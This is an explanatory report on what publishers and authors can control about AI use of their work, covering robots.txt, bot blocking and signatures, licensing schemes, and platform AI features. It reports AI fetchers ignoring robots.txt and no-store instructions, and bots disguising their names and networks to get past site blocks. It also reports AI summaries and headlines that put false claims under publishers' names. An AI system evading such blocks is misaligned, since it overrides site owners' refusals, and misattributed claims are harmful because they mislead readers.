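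Chen and colleagues have the most recent measurements of user-triggered fetchers, from September to November 2026. They put a unique code on each test page, asked AI services questions about the pages and matched the answers to their server logs. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, so it could not have been following any rules there. The researchers could not attribute any robots.txt requests to xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Their test sites allowed every crawler, so the study doesn't show whether Anthropic's fetcher obeys a refusal.

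Chen and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that scrapers comply less as the rules get stricter. A bot that obeys a ban on one folder may still ignore a site-wide ban, the kind most publishers who object to AI want.

TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to websites, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. PPC Land later reported a TollBit figure of 15% for AI page fetchers in Europe. TollBit earns more when publishers distrust robots.txt. Its 2025 figure also covers all AI bots, so it presumably combines requests that break an operator's promise to obey robots.txt with fetches that operators openly exempt from it. A rise is plausible given what university researchers saw, but publishers can't tell from these percentages which companies to worry about.

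A publisher can expect robots.txt to stop the big companies' training and search crawlers most of the time. For user-triggered visits, whether it works depends on which assistant the reader uses.

### Blocking, signatures and logins

To enforce its refusal, a publisher has to block crawlers on its server or in the network in front of it. In December 2024, Cloudflare launched a tool that turns a site's robots.txt rules into firewall rules, PPC Land reported. A crawler that ignores the file then gets an error message instead of the article.

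Companies that block crawlers at the network level can also set the default for site owners. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a default that Cloudflare planned to introduce for every new domain on 15 September 2026. It would block training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertising unless the owner opted out. Cloudflare would apply the rule for the most restricted purpose to any crawler with several purposes, so a company that uses one crawler for search and training risks losing access for both. More than a fifth of the web sits behind Cloudflare, which makes this a much larger decision than Shoptet's. It is also harder to study, because network blocks do not appear in the files that Lawenda collected, so Lawenda's figures probably understate the influence of such companies.

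A server must recognise a bot before it can block it, and bots choose the names they send. In Chen and colleagues' tests, xAI's requests carried the names of ordinary browsers and came from more than a thousand networks, so a site could hardly block them without also blocking readers. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against this, so its report deserves some caution. Other operators' scrapers also use the names of reputable crawlers, which damages those crawlers' reputations.

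Web Bot Auth, a method for signing requests, helps sites detect bots that falsely use another company's name. An AI company creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a directory on its own website. Its bot signs each request with the secret key. The *Gazette*'s server, or Cloudflare on the paper's behalf, looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can still call itself OAI-SearchBot, but it can't produce a valid signature without OpenAI's secret key. The IETF's working group on the method adopted a draft on 1 September 2026 and aims to make it a formal standard.

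A valid signature identifies the company behind a request. As Chowdhury stresses, it does not prove that the company has been truthful about its purpose, and it does not control what happens to the text after delivery. It also can't force a bot to sign. The *Gazette* can't turn away every unsigned visitor, because its readers' browsers don't sign requests either. It could, however, give signed crawlers access that it denies to unknown programs, for example to its archive. Chowdhury also proposes that the bot sign a statement of purpose, such as search or training. If the company later uses the page for something else, the publisher at least has the signed statement as evidence.

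Logins and paywalls don't need to recognise bots, provided that the server withholds the article until the reader has logged in. They are the strongest control a source has, but also the one with the greatest drawback, because they turn away casual readers along with the bots. A publisher can reduce this loss by letting search crawlers in, but a search company then holds a copy of the article, and the publisher again depends on that company's rules.

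### What blocking cannot reach

A publisher's block applies only to future requests to one server, but AI products often already have the text or get it from somebody else.

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, traced which crawlers supply chatbots with web content. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies that showed each crawler different details. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that placed Alice in New York had evidently drawn on the first crawler's copy. Of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers, 10 repeated details shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Claude's use of Brave's search engine was already public. Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen both repeated details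 from Google's crawler, a source neither company had documented using.

The *Gazette* could therefore block every crawler that Perplexity declares and still appear in its answers. To close that route, it might have to leave Google's index, which few publishers can realistically do. An AI product may not need the full article anyway. PPC Land describes systems that work from the titles and snippets on a search results page without fetching the article.

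Seiden and colleagues then took half of their sites offline and gave the other half a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots. They questioned the chatbots again after one week and after two. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned material from both groups of sites. Only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped returning material from either group. The other companies or their search suppliers had collected the pages while the sites were open, so the result doesn't show that they disobeyed the new file. A site that disallowed bots from its first day might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

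AI companies also keep copies of the pages they fetch for users. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. OpenAI reused its copy for about half an hour, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more. A site can mark a page "no-store" to instruct others not to keep it, but OpenAI and xAI ignored this. Anthropic began fetching new copies of such pages on the test sites in mid-October 2026, but it still gave old values from a public data service that uses the same instruction.

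A publisher that blocks an assistant in response to an error may therefore prolong the error. Suppose the *Gazette* prints the wrong vote count, corrects it an hour later and then blocks an assistant that is still repeating the mistake. The assistant can no longer collect the correction, and it may go on attributing the wrong number to the paper until its old copy expires.

AI products can also be slow to respond when a site lifts a block. Chen and colleagues made pages return errors, including the "forbidden" message that servers often send to unwanted bots, and then restored them. Anthropic's service kept reporting the pages as broken for the rest of the test, up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's service did not try to fetch them again for about 25 minutes, and even after it fetched the restored page, 70% of its answers still quoted the error.

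Other copies are outside the publisher's control. If the *Gazette* sells its pool story to a national news site, that site's settings govern the syndicated copy. Public archives such as Common Crawl also hold copies, and many publishers overlook them. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's own bot conflicted with its rules for Common Crawl's bot. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that blocked AI crawlers by name, the share that also blocked Common Crawl ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Depending on the country, 20% to 42% of these sites named only one company's crawlers.

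## What do licences and paid agreements control?

A licence lets a publisher or creator permit a use on conditions, such as payment or a visible credit. The *Gazette* might welcome AI answers about the swimming pool if each one named the paper and linked to its article. If an AI company signs an agreement on those terms, the paper can enforce them. Publishers can also post licence terms for any bot to read, but then it is much less clear that the bot's operator has agreed to them.

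### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a format for licence terms that a program can read. The non-profit RSL Collective launched it in September 2025, and Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* also lists the publisher People Inc. among the first participants. A publisher writes its terms in a file and gives the file's address in robots.txt, on a line that begins `License:`. The *Gazette*'s file might include:

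```
<content url="/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">search ai-index ai-input</permits>
    <payment type="attribution">
      <standard>[address of the full licence]</standard>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) takes `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train` from Cloudflare's Content Signals, so `ai-input` again covers AI answers and summaries. It adds `ai-index`, for storing a page in an AI system's retrieval database, and `ai-all`, for every AI use, including ones the list doesn't name yet. A list of permitted uses excludes everything it omits, so the *Gazette* has refused training by leaving `ai-train` off its list. If it had listed only `ai-input`, it would also have withdrawn permission for ordinary search listings. RSL has no category for translation, so the *Gazette* still can't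 permit Polish translations while refusing summaries.

A publisher can vary the terms by country and by the kind of organisation that runs the bot. For example, it might let schools and universities use its articles for free. But a pupil's question to a commercial assistant about the pool would not count as educational use, because RSL classifies the bot's operator, not the reader.

Engadget lists five kinds of terms: free use, attribution, subscription, payment per crawl and payment per inference, under which an AI company pays only when it uses the work to generate a response. The *Gazette* has chosen attribution, so an answer that uses its work must include a visible credit and a working link. The IETF's draft vocabulary can't express this condition. The condition doesn't cover accuracy, so an assistant could name the paper, link to the article and still invent a quotation from the council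 leader.

The RSL file does not block bots by itself. A publisher can choose to add a licence server, which issues a digital token to each bot that accepts the terms, and then configure its website to turn away bots without a token. Unless the file sets a different period, an AI company may rely on its copy for 30 days before checking for changes, so a publisher that withdraws permission may have to wait a month before the company sees the new terms.

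### Yahoo signs up

More than 1,500 publishers, technology companies and other organisations have announced support for RSL, according to the RSL Collective's *written evidence (AIC0023)* to the British Parliament. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because publishers that support RSL hope to receive money, and it is harder to find AI companies that will pay it.

Yahoo became the first licensee of the RSL Collective in November 2026, taking a licence for its AI search engine, Scout (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta had not signed up by then. The collective is renaming itself the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) and had more than 3,000 member media brands at the launch, according to Seyfferth (2026, *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*).

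Yahoo is an unusual customer. One of its employees co-edited the RSL specification, and it owns news sites, so it may gain if AI companies pay publishers. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that a company without those interests would sign.

The RSL Collective works somewhat like the organisations that collect royalties for songwriters. Many publishers point to one shared licence, and an AI company that accepts it gets access to all of their sites, according to the collective's *Standard licenses*. Yahoo pays a blanket fee set as a percentage of its revenue. The percentage rises with revenue, which is meant to keep the price low for new entrants. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, declined to tell Guaglione how much Yahoo was paying.

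According to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), a publisher's share of the collective's fee depends on whether the AI product retrieves its work, grounds an answer in it or displays it, and on whether the answer credits the publisher. An article used only to check a fact might earn less. These rules give publishers a financial reason to care about missing credits. They also require somebody to keep a record of who contributed to each answer, which the *Gazette* does not have today.

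It is too early to say whether publishers will earn much from collective licensing. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, described a "$100 billion opportunity" to news publishers. Guaglione cites the analytics firm Mather Economics, which estimates that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Mather based this estimate on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to agree to pay.

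### Paying for each page or each answer

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl relies less on trust. A site chooses whether to allow, block or charge each AI crawler that Cloudflare can identify. If a crawler has to pay and hasn't, Cloudflare withholds the article and returns a "Payment Required" message. Cloudflare also handles the payment. It has run the system as a private test since July 2025.

Fetches are easy to count, but a price per fetch is a poor measure of how much an AI company benefits. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can use one fetched copy to answer several customers. Other fetched pages never contribute to an answer. In July 2026, Cloudflare said that it was beginning to turn the system into Pay Per Use, which pays a publisher when its work appears in an answer. According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare describes this as an experiment with two smaller companies, Ceramic.ai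 and You.com. Pay Per Use should match payment to value more closely, but publishers can't check the count themselves, because a publisher like the *Gazette* sees fetches in its server logs but doesn't see the answers.

Both Cloudflare systems require a site to send its traffic through Cloudflare. Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal would let any site set prices from its own server. Chowdhury argues that robots.txt fails as a licensing system in four ways:

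1. It leads to incoherent policies. Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains and found that sites' robots.txt files often contradicted their own terms of service. The terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a large training data set.
2. Websites can't agree on what to put in it. GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often block by name, and also the one they most often allow by name.
3. Crawlers can ignore it or give a false name.
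4. It is too blunt. More than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classifies come from bots with mixed purposes, so a site that blocks training may also disappear from search.

The second argument is the weakest. GPTBot is famous, and websites may simply want different things from it, which would be true under any licensing system. The other three describe real defects, and terms.txt addresses them with prices for each purpose and each part of a site:

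```
Path: /articles/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search allow use=reference
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.002 USD/request
```

Under these terms, a company would pay a dollar to fetch 500 articles for training. Its bot signs the request, declares its purpose and attaches a payment voucher. The server checks all three and returns the article with a signed receipt, so both sides have evidence of what the company received and on what terms. A reader's AI agent could also prove that the reader subscribes without revealing their identity.

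The second line is the weak point. Readers' browsers don't sign their requests, so open pages have to stay free to unsigned visitors, and only honest companies would pay for them. Chowdhury's prototype added less than a millisecond to each request, which suggests that servers could handle the extra work but doesn't show whether AI companies would take part.

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, proposed CC signals in June 2025 for people who want to share their work with AI developers but expect something in return. Every version includes a request for credit. People can also request money or other support for themselves, a contribution to the wider commons, or that the AI system be open. These requests rely more on goodwill than on contract law, because Creative Commons wants them to become social norms. Creative Commons also helped to develop RSL, which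 offers similar conditions in a licence.

### When do posted terms bind a company?

Contract terms posted online generally bind a company only if it has notice of them and does something that counts as accepting them. Paying Cloudflare's charge or obtaining a token from an RSL licence server would normally be enough. Fetching an article from a site that keeps its licence in a separate file is much less likely to be enough.

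An American case from 2004 gives publishers some hope. The web company Verio used software to query Register.com's database of domain owners every day, and Register.com sent its terms of use with each answer. The appeal court held that because Verio knew the terms, it could not keep taking the data and deny that it had agreed to them. The *Gazette* could make a similar argument if its logs show that a company's bot read the RSL file and then collected articles. Unfortunately, this gives a company a reason to keep its bot from reading the file.

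Terms and licences may not always give publishers control. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out, even though it had accounts on both. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* describes it as an open question whether RSL licences are enforceable, and adds that collective licensing may raise antitrust problems.

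Copyright applies whether or not an AI company has agreed to anything. If producing an AI answer would infringe the *Gazette*'s copyright, the company needs permission, and the RSL file sets out how to get it. A company that ignores the file then has no licence to rely on. But if the law already permits the use, posting a price does not create a debt under copyright law. The value of a posted licence therefore depends heavily on whether AI answers infringe copyright, which courts are still deciding.

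### What negotiated deals say about answers

Large publishers can avoid this uncertainty by negotiating contracts, but most of these are secret, which is a problem for everyone else. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes the agreements between publishers and major AI companies as confidential, so most public information about them comes from what the parties choose to announce.

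Companies announcing these deals most readily mention links and credit. When the German publisher Axel Springer made a deal with OpenAI in December 2023, the companies said that ChatGPT would summarise the publisher's articles, including some behind paywalls, with attribution and links to the full text. *Le Monde* told its readers in March 2024 that, under its own OpenAI deal, references to its articles would come with the newspaper's logo, a link and the articles' titles. The agreement left out photographs and news agency copy, which shows that a newspaper can license only the rights it holds.

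Some publishers have also disclosed limits on extracts. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, told investors in May 2024 that its agreement with Microsoft restricted verbatim extracts and recognised the importance of detailed citations, but it did not publish the limit. The book publisher HarperCollins provides a rare case of a training licence that also controls a model's answers. When it asked authors later that year to license their books for AI training, the terms limited the model's output to no more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book.

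A cap on extracts protects a publisher against substitution but does little against misattribution, since an invented quotation can be only eight words long. The public descriptions of these four deals don't mention an accuracy standard or a right to have wrong answers corrected. The contracts themselves may contain such terms, and publishers would have good reason to ask for them.

A useful contract for the *Gazette* would require an AI company to use quotation marks only for words that appear in the article, and to put the credit beside the claim it supports. It would also set a deadline for replacing old copies after a correction, since some assistants keep outdated pages for a day or more. When the agreement ends, the company would have to stop basing answers on the *Gazette* and delete its stored copies.

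Even a contract like this would bind only the company that signed it. An assistant may get its text from another company's search index, as Claude does from Brave's. A publisher with an Anthropic contract might therefore also need one with Brave. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that some American newspapers have sued Brave instead.

### Google's payments and Microsoft's marketplace

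Google announced its first AI pilot deals with news publishers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, in December 2025. The pilots included AI overviews of articles on the publishers' own Google News pages. In 2026 Google offered payments to about a hundred invited publishers. MediaPost's *Google Eyes Broader Publisher Licensing* (2026) reports that by June Google was seeking broader permissions, including the right to train its models on publishers' work.

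Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* that the new paid deals prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing. Tobitt also cites a *New York Post* report that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot deals if they opted out of AI Overviews.

If these reports are right, a publisher that takes the money gives up the control that Google introduced in Search Console a few months later. Selling permission is the normal purpose of a licence, but Google bundles permission for AI Overviews with a separate commercial programme and chooses which publishers to invite. A publisher outside the programme gets no payment for leaving its articles in AI Overviews, and threatening to opt out gives it leverage only if it can afford to do so.

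Microsoft introduced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set the terms on which AI products may use their work for grounding, and Microsoft reports to them on how those products use it. The Associated Press, Condé Nast and People Inc. helped design the marketplace, and Yahoo was one of the first outside buyers. Microsoft says the marketplace is open to publishers of all sizes.

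Usage reports would give small publishers information they lack, but a report that an assistant used the pool story twelve times doesn't show whether the assistant described the vote accurately. Microsoft is also in an awkward position because it both runs the marketplace and uses publishers' work in its own assistant, Copilot.

### Meta tries to write the licence itself

In October 2026, Meta tried to obtain permission to crawl businesses' websites through new commercial terms for those using Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger. It planned to apply the terms from 30 October. *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), from the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for more than 2,000 American publishers, quotes a clause that let Meta "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve or crawl" any domain associated with a business's products or services. Meta could also create "test credentials",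 which the Alliance feared it would use to get past registration walls.

Continued use of Meta's products would count as acceptance, so a newspaper that objected would have to stop using them for business. Publishers rely on the same logic when they post licence terms for AI companies, but Meta's position is much stronger. The *Gazette* can hardly deny that it has a Facebook page, while an AI company can deny that it ever saw the *Gazette*'s licence file.

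Meta replied that the terms concerned its advertising and business products and were "not about scraping news sites". It also said that publishers could still block its crawlers in robots.txt. The Alliance pointed out that the terms did not commit Meta to respecting such a block, and that publishers generally have to allow Meta's advertising crawler for their advertisements to work. The terms did not limit what Meta could do with the pages this crawler collected.

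During the dispute, Meta removed the word "train" on 16 October and limited the purpose to advertising and business products, Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*, the British preview still had the training sentence two days later, but it was gone by the evening of 23 October. Meta moved the terms' start date to 20 November that day.

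Meta's new terms did not take effect on 20 November as planned. Courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions against them, and the CMA had opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. On 5 November, Meta paused the change indefinitely. It later said it would consult news organisations in three stages and show them a new draft in early 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026). Meta has not set a new start date.

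Meta has paused a proposal to extend the crawling permission that ad buyers had already granted (Southern, 2026, *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*). Its older advertising terms still let it crawl advertisers' websites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). A newspaper that has bought Facebook advertisements to attract subscribers may therefore have granted Meta a licence without noticing.

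### Who can get what?

| | Large publisher | Small site | Single author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contract | Possible, sometimes with terms on logos, links and extracts | Unlikely | Usually only through a publisher |
| Standard paid licence | ILC or Microsoft's marketplace, and Google's programme by invitation | ILC, and in principle Microsoft's marketplace | ILC, for work that the author controls |
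| Charge for access | Yes | Yes, if its network provider offers it | Only on the author's own site |
| Posted conditions | RSL or CC signals | RSL or CC signals | The same on the author's own site, or a consent register |
| Control over how an answer looks | Some, through negotiation | Can ask for credit and a link | Can ask for credit |

The collective licence probably helps small sites most. The *Gazette* is unlikely to get a meeting with OpenAI, and a lawyer might cost it more than a licence would earn. Through the ILC, it can offer its articles on the same terms as far larger publishers. But it has to accept a standard deal, so it can't negotiate its own rules on corrections. It also earns nothing from AI companies that refuse to join, which currently make up nearly all of the market.

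Authors are in the weakest position, because someone else often controls the website or holds the rights. HarperCollins, however, asked its authors individually for permission and offered $2,500 per book to those who agreed. A freelance photographer at the *Gazette* may not get that choice if her contract lets the paper license her pictures.

She can still register her wishes for free with the Human Consent Foundation, formerly RSL Media. The foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* lets her mark each use as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. The terms can include credit or payment, but the foundation states that it is not a licensing organisation, so it won't negotiate a fee for her. Her entry is another preference signal, which works only if an AI company looks it up and chooses to follow it.

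## What can a source control on platforms and devices it does not run?

Website signals and most licences deal with copies that a company collects from a publisher's site. But the *Gazette* also sends alerts to readers' phones and appears in Google's feeds. It could publish an e-book about the swimming pool on Kindle, or put a video of the council meeting on YouTube. In each case, another company controls what readers see and can reword or alter the work, whatever the paper's robots.txt file contains. The paper can refuse only if that company offers a way to refuse.

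### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features, can condense several iPhone alerts from one app into a single summary. In December 2024, within days of the feature's British launch, a summary of BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*. Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, so readers had good reason to think the BBC had reported that he had.

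Willison (2024), a programmer, noted that the same feature had also reduced a *New York Times* headline about an international arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison understood that a small Apple model writes these summaries on the phone. If so, the BBC had nothing to block, just as a publisher can't block a browser's "summarise" button. Willison concluded that it is irresponsible to leave headline summaries to a model without human review. Requiring that review would in practice rule the feature out, because each phone summarises its owner's particular set of alerts.

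The BBC complained to Apple and asked it to "fix the problem" (Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*). The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to disable the feature (MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*, 2024). Apple at first declined to comment. In January 2025 it promised to make clearer when its AI had changed the words of a notification (The Verge's *Apple says it will ‘clarify’ AI summaries after botching BBC headlines*). Such a label shows readers that the BBC didn't write the sentence, but they may still believe that the BBC reported the event.

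On 16 January 2025, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and later that month for all users. Apple restored the summaries in September 2025 with iOS 26. The phone's owner now chooses whether to include news, on a screen warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning. Apple also puts summaries in italics to distinguish them from ordinary alerts.

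An iPhone's owner can turn summaries off for any app, but none of the controls Apple announced during the dispute is available to the app's publisher. The BBC can ask readers to change their settings, but to be certain that no iPhone will reword its alerts, it has to stop sending them. Apple's warning gives readers a fair idea of the risk, but the BBC's reputation is still exposed to a risk that the BBC didn't accept.

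### Google's headlines in Discover

In late 2025, Google began putting AI-written headlines on some stories in Discover, its personalised feed of articles on phones. In one article, the technology site 9to5Google had advised readers not to expect much extra speed from a newer type of wireless charger. Google's headline for it was "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which 9to5Google called "simply false".

Google described its AI replacements for news headlines as a small experiment, but within about two months it was calling them a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". In January 2026 it put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that explained why this claim was wrong. Hollister, an editor at The Verge, collected this and many other examples in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. The Verge's parent company is suing Google over advertising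 technology, but anyone can compare the headlines with the articles.

Google replied that each headline belongs to an overview of a topic that several sites have covered, and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline". But *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that these items often link to just one story, and Hollister found that they use the publishers' pictures. A reader who sees a false headline above a PCMag link will blame PCMag, regardless of how Google's system produced it. If the headline is Google's own work, Google could put its name on it. Instead, a notice that the content was "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" appeared only after the reader pressed "See more". MobileSyrup (2025) pointed out that the notice didn't specify whether AI had written the headline, the summary or both.

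By June 2026, Google was also replacing some links in Discover with AI-written posts of about two sentences, followed by publishers' logos. Nicola Agius, who oversees search and Discover at the British publisher Reach, found that one post, about Jennifer Lopez attending a concert, cited 14 publishers. One had written about Lopez's outfit and another about her relationship with her daughter, so the summary didn't fit all the articles it cited (Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*). Agius could open only the main publisher's link. Google said readers could reach the other articles through the cluster of stories at the bottom of the post. In October, some source links in Discover's summaries stopped responding to clicks. Google's Rajan Patel blamed a bug in an experiment that the company had since turned off (Southern (2026), in *Google: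 Disabled Discover Clicks Were A Bug In An Experiment*).

Publishers can now use a Search Console setting to remove their sites from AI Overviews. The setting also covers generative AI features in Discover, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026). Google says in *Search generative AI control* that pages from an excluded site won't be used to generate an AI "response or preview". If Google's headlines are part of an AI overview, as Google says, the setting should stop them too. It first became available in June 2026, about six months after the headlines appeared, and sites are included unless they opt out.

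Google has also told a British parliamentary committee that its older controls on extract length apply in Discover (Google). These controls offer little protection against a bad headline, because even a four-word headline can be false.

A site that opts out of the AI features can still appear elsewhere in Discover, and most news publishers would want to. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers, which found that Discover's share of their traffic from Google rose from 37% to about 68%.

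Google may eventually rely less on individual articles. *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) describes an internal roadmap for a feed that could tell people about events nobody has written up. Google may never build this feed, but if it does, a publisher's opt-out would have no effect on items that use none of the publisher's work.

### Google's headlines in search results

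No tag guarantees that Google will show the publisher's headline in ordinary search results. Google has replaced page titles for years, usually with other words from the page. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 80,000 titles in which Google had changed 61%, and a follow-up in which it had changed 76%.

In early 2026, Google tested a language model that rewrote headlines. The Verge had reported in a headline that an AI tool for "cheating on everything" had not helped its writer cheat on anything. Google's version, "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", left out that result. Another headline became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Search Engine Journal found that this phrase did not appear in the article, while Google told CJR that the model had generated it from text on the page. Both accounts can be true if the model paraphrased. Readers had no way to know that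 Google had changed the headline.

Google said that if it launched anything based on the test, it "would not be using a generative model", according to 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*. In April it told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out. Publishers have some reason to be sceptical, because Google also called the Discover headlines a small experiment shortly before making them permanent. But its statement about Search is much more specific and would be awkward to reverse.

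The *Gazette* can write a clear title in the page's code, but Google treats it as a preference. Google's *Influencing your title links in search results* states that the company "can't manually change title links for individual sites". Blocking Googlebot could make things worse, because Google may still list a page it can't crawl and take the title from sources such as the words other sites use when they link to it. The *Gazette* can edit the page and ask for a new crawl if it finds a misleading title, but few people may still be searching for the council vote by the time Google updates it.

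### Kindle's "Ask This Book"

Amazon introduced "Ask This Book" in December 2025 on some Kindle devices and in its iPhone app. It lets readers ask a chatbot about a book they have bought or borrowed. If a *Gazette* reporter published a book about the pool, a reader could ask why the council leader changed sides and get an answer inside the book.

The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, says Amazon didn't ask authors or publishers for permission. An Amazon spokesperson said the feature was "always on" to provide a consistent reading experience, and authors and publishers could not opt titles out (Reactor). Kindlepreneur, a self-publishing blog, mentions no setting for authors and no way for them to review or correct the answers.

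Keeping a feature consistent across all works is a weak reason for refusing an opt-out. In 2009, after the Authors Guild objected to a Kindle feature that read books aloud, Amazon let rights holders turn it off for individual titles. The Kindle survived even though the feature worked on some books and not others.

According to Writer Beware (2025), Amazon has confirmed that "Ask This Book" uses a "standalone" instance of an AI model and bases its answers solely on the text of the reader's book. This should prevent the chatbot from mixing in claims from a hostile review or another book with a similar title. But a model can still misread the text it is given. Reactor reported that Amazon had paused its AI recaps of television shows after one for *Fallout* turned out to be full of mistakes. The recaps are a different product, so they don't show how often the Kindle answers are wrong, but authors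 have reason to want a way to check those answers.

Authors would struggle to do this now because they depend on readers to report bad answers, and Amazon told the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that readers can't copy or share the answers. The restriction does help protect the book's text from piracy.

The Guild mainly objects that Amazon has turned the book into a new product. It compares this product to an annotated edition or an enhanced e-book, for which a publisher would normally need a licence from the author. Amazon could reply that the reader has paid for the book and is only asking about its contents. That argument would be stronger if readers were using their own tool, but Amazon built this one and added it to every eligible title.

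### YouTube's alterations and dubs

In 2025, creators noticed that YouTube was using machine learning to alter some of their Shorts (brief vertical videos) after upload, without telling them. The musician and video maker Rhett Shull complained that changing a creator's work "without my consent or knowledge" damages the audience's trust, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using "machine learning" to tweak creators' Shorts*. Even technical improvements can damage trust, because viewers may suspect that a creator with oddly smooth skin used AI to make the video. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, contrasted YouTube's changes with a phone's camera settings, which the person filming can control (Net Influencer).

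YouTube now gives creators the opt-out it promised. YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements* describes two boxes that a creator can untick, one for picture and one for sound. The boxes appear only in the desktop version of YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their channels, and unticking them affects only future uploads.

YouTube also lets viewers turn some enhancements on and off. If a creator refuses enhancements for the whole channel, viewers may lose these options, including one that makes speech easier to hear over background noise. YouTube therefore lets a viewer's accessibility settings override the creator's choice in some cases. This seems a sensible compromise, since a creator who dislikes artificial sharpening probably doesn't mind viewers making speech clearer.

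Dubbing changes a video much more. YouTube detects the language of a new upload and generates dubbed versions in other languages. It publishes these by default, except in languages where it still considers the feature experimental (PPC Land). The video's description labels them "auto-dubbed", and viewers can switch back to the original audio, but YouTube saves that choice only for that video.

Suppose the *Gazette* uploads its recording of the council leader saying "Nobody on this council wants to close a pool." If the Polish dub leaves out "Nobody", viewers will hear the leader say the opposite. A Polish speaker with little English may not notice the error, and the dub's label is in the description, which many viewers never open.

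The *Gazette* has better options with YouTube's dubbing than with the other products. It can turn dubbing off for its whole channel, or ask to review dubs before YouTube publishes them. It can also remove a bad dub without taking down the original video. Most website signals can't express the paper's preference for translation without AI summaries, but on YouTube it can have a Polish speaker check the Polish version.

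YouTube gives creators less control over "Reimagine", a feature that lets people use AI to remix other creators' Shorts. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the feature was on by default in May 2026, and creators could not turn it off for a whole channel. They had to use a computer to exclude their existing Shorts, and then exclude each new one individually.

### Have sources already agreed?

People who upload work to a platform accept its terms, so the platform may already have permission to change it. YouTube's terms give it a broad licence to use uploads in connection with its service, including the right to "prepare derivative works". A dub fits that description fairly well, so YouTube could probably remove the setting that lets creators turn off dubbing without breaking its contract with them.

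Amazon's position is less clear, because it has not publicly identified a contract term that permits "Ask This Book". Publishers Lunch asked which rights Amazon was relying on and got no answer. Amazon's standard terms for self-published authors let it store, index and reformat a book in order to distribute it. Amazon might argue that these terms cover finding passages relevant to a reader's question, but they less clearly cover writing new text about those passages. Large publishers negotiate their own confidential contracts with Amazon, so its rights may differ from book to book.

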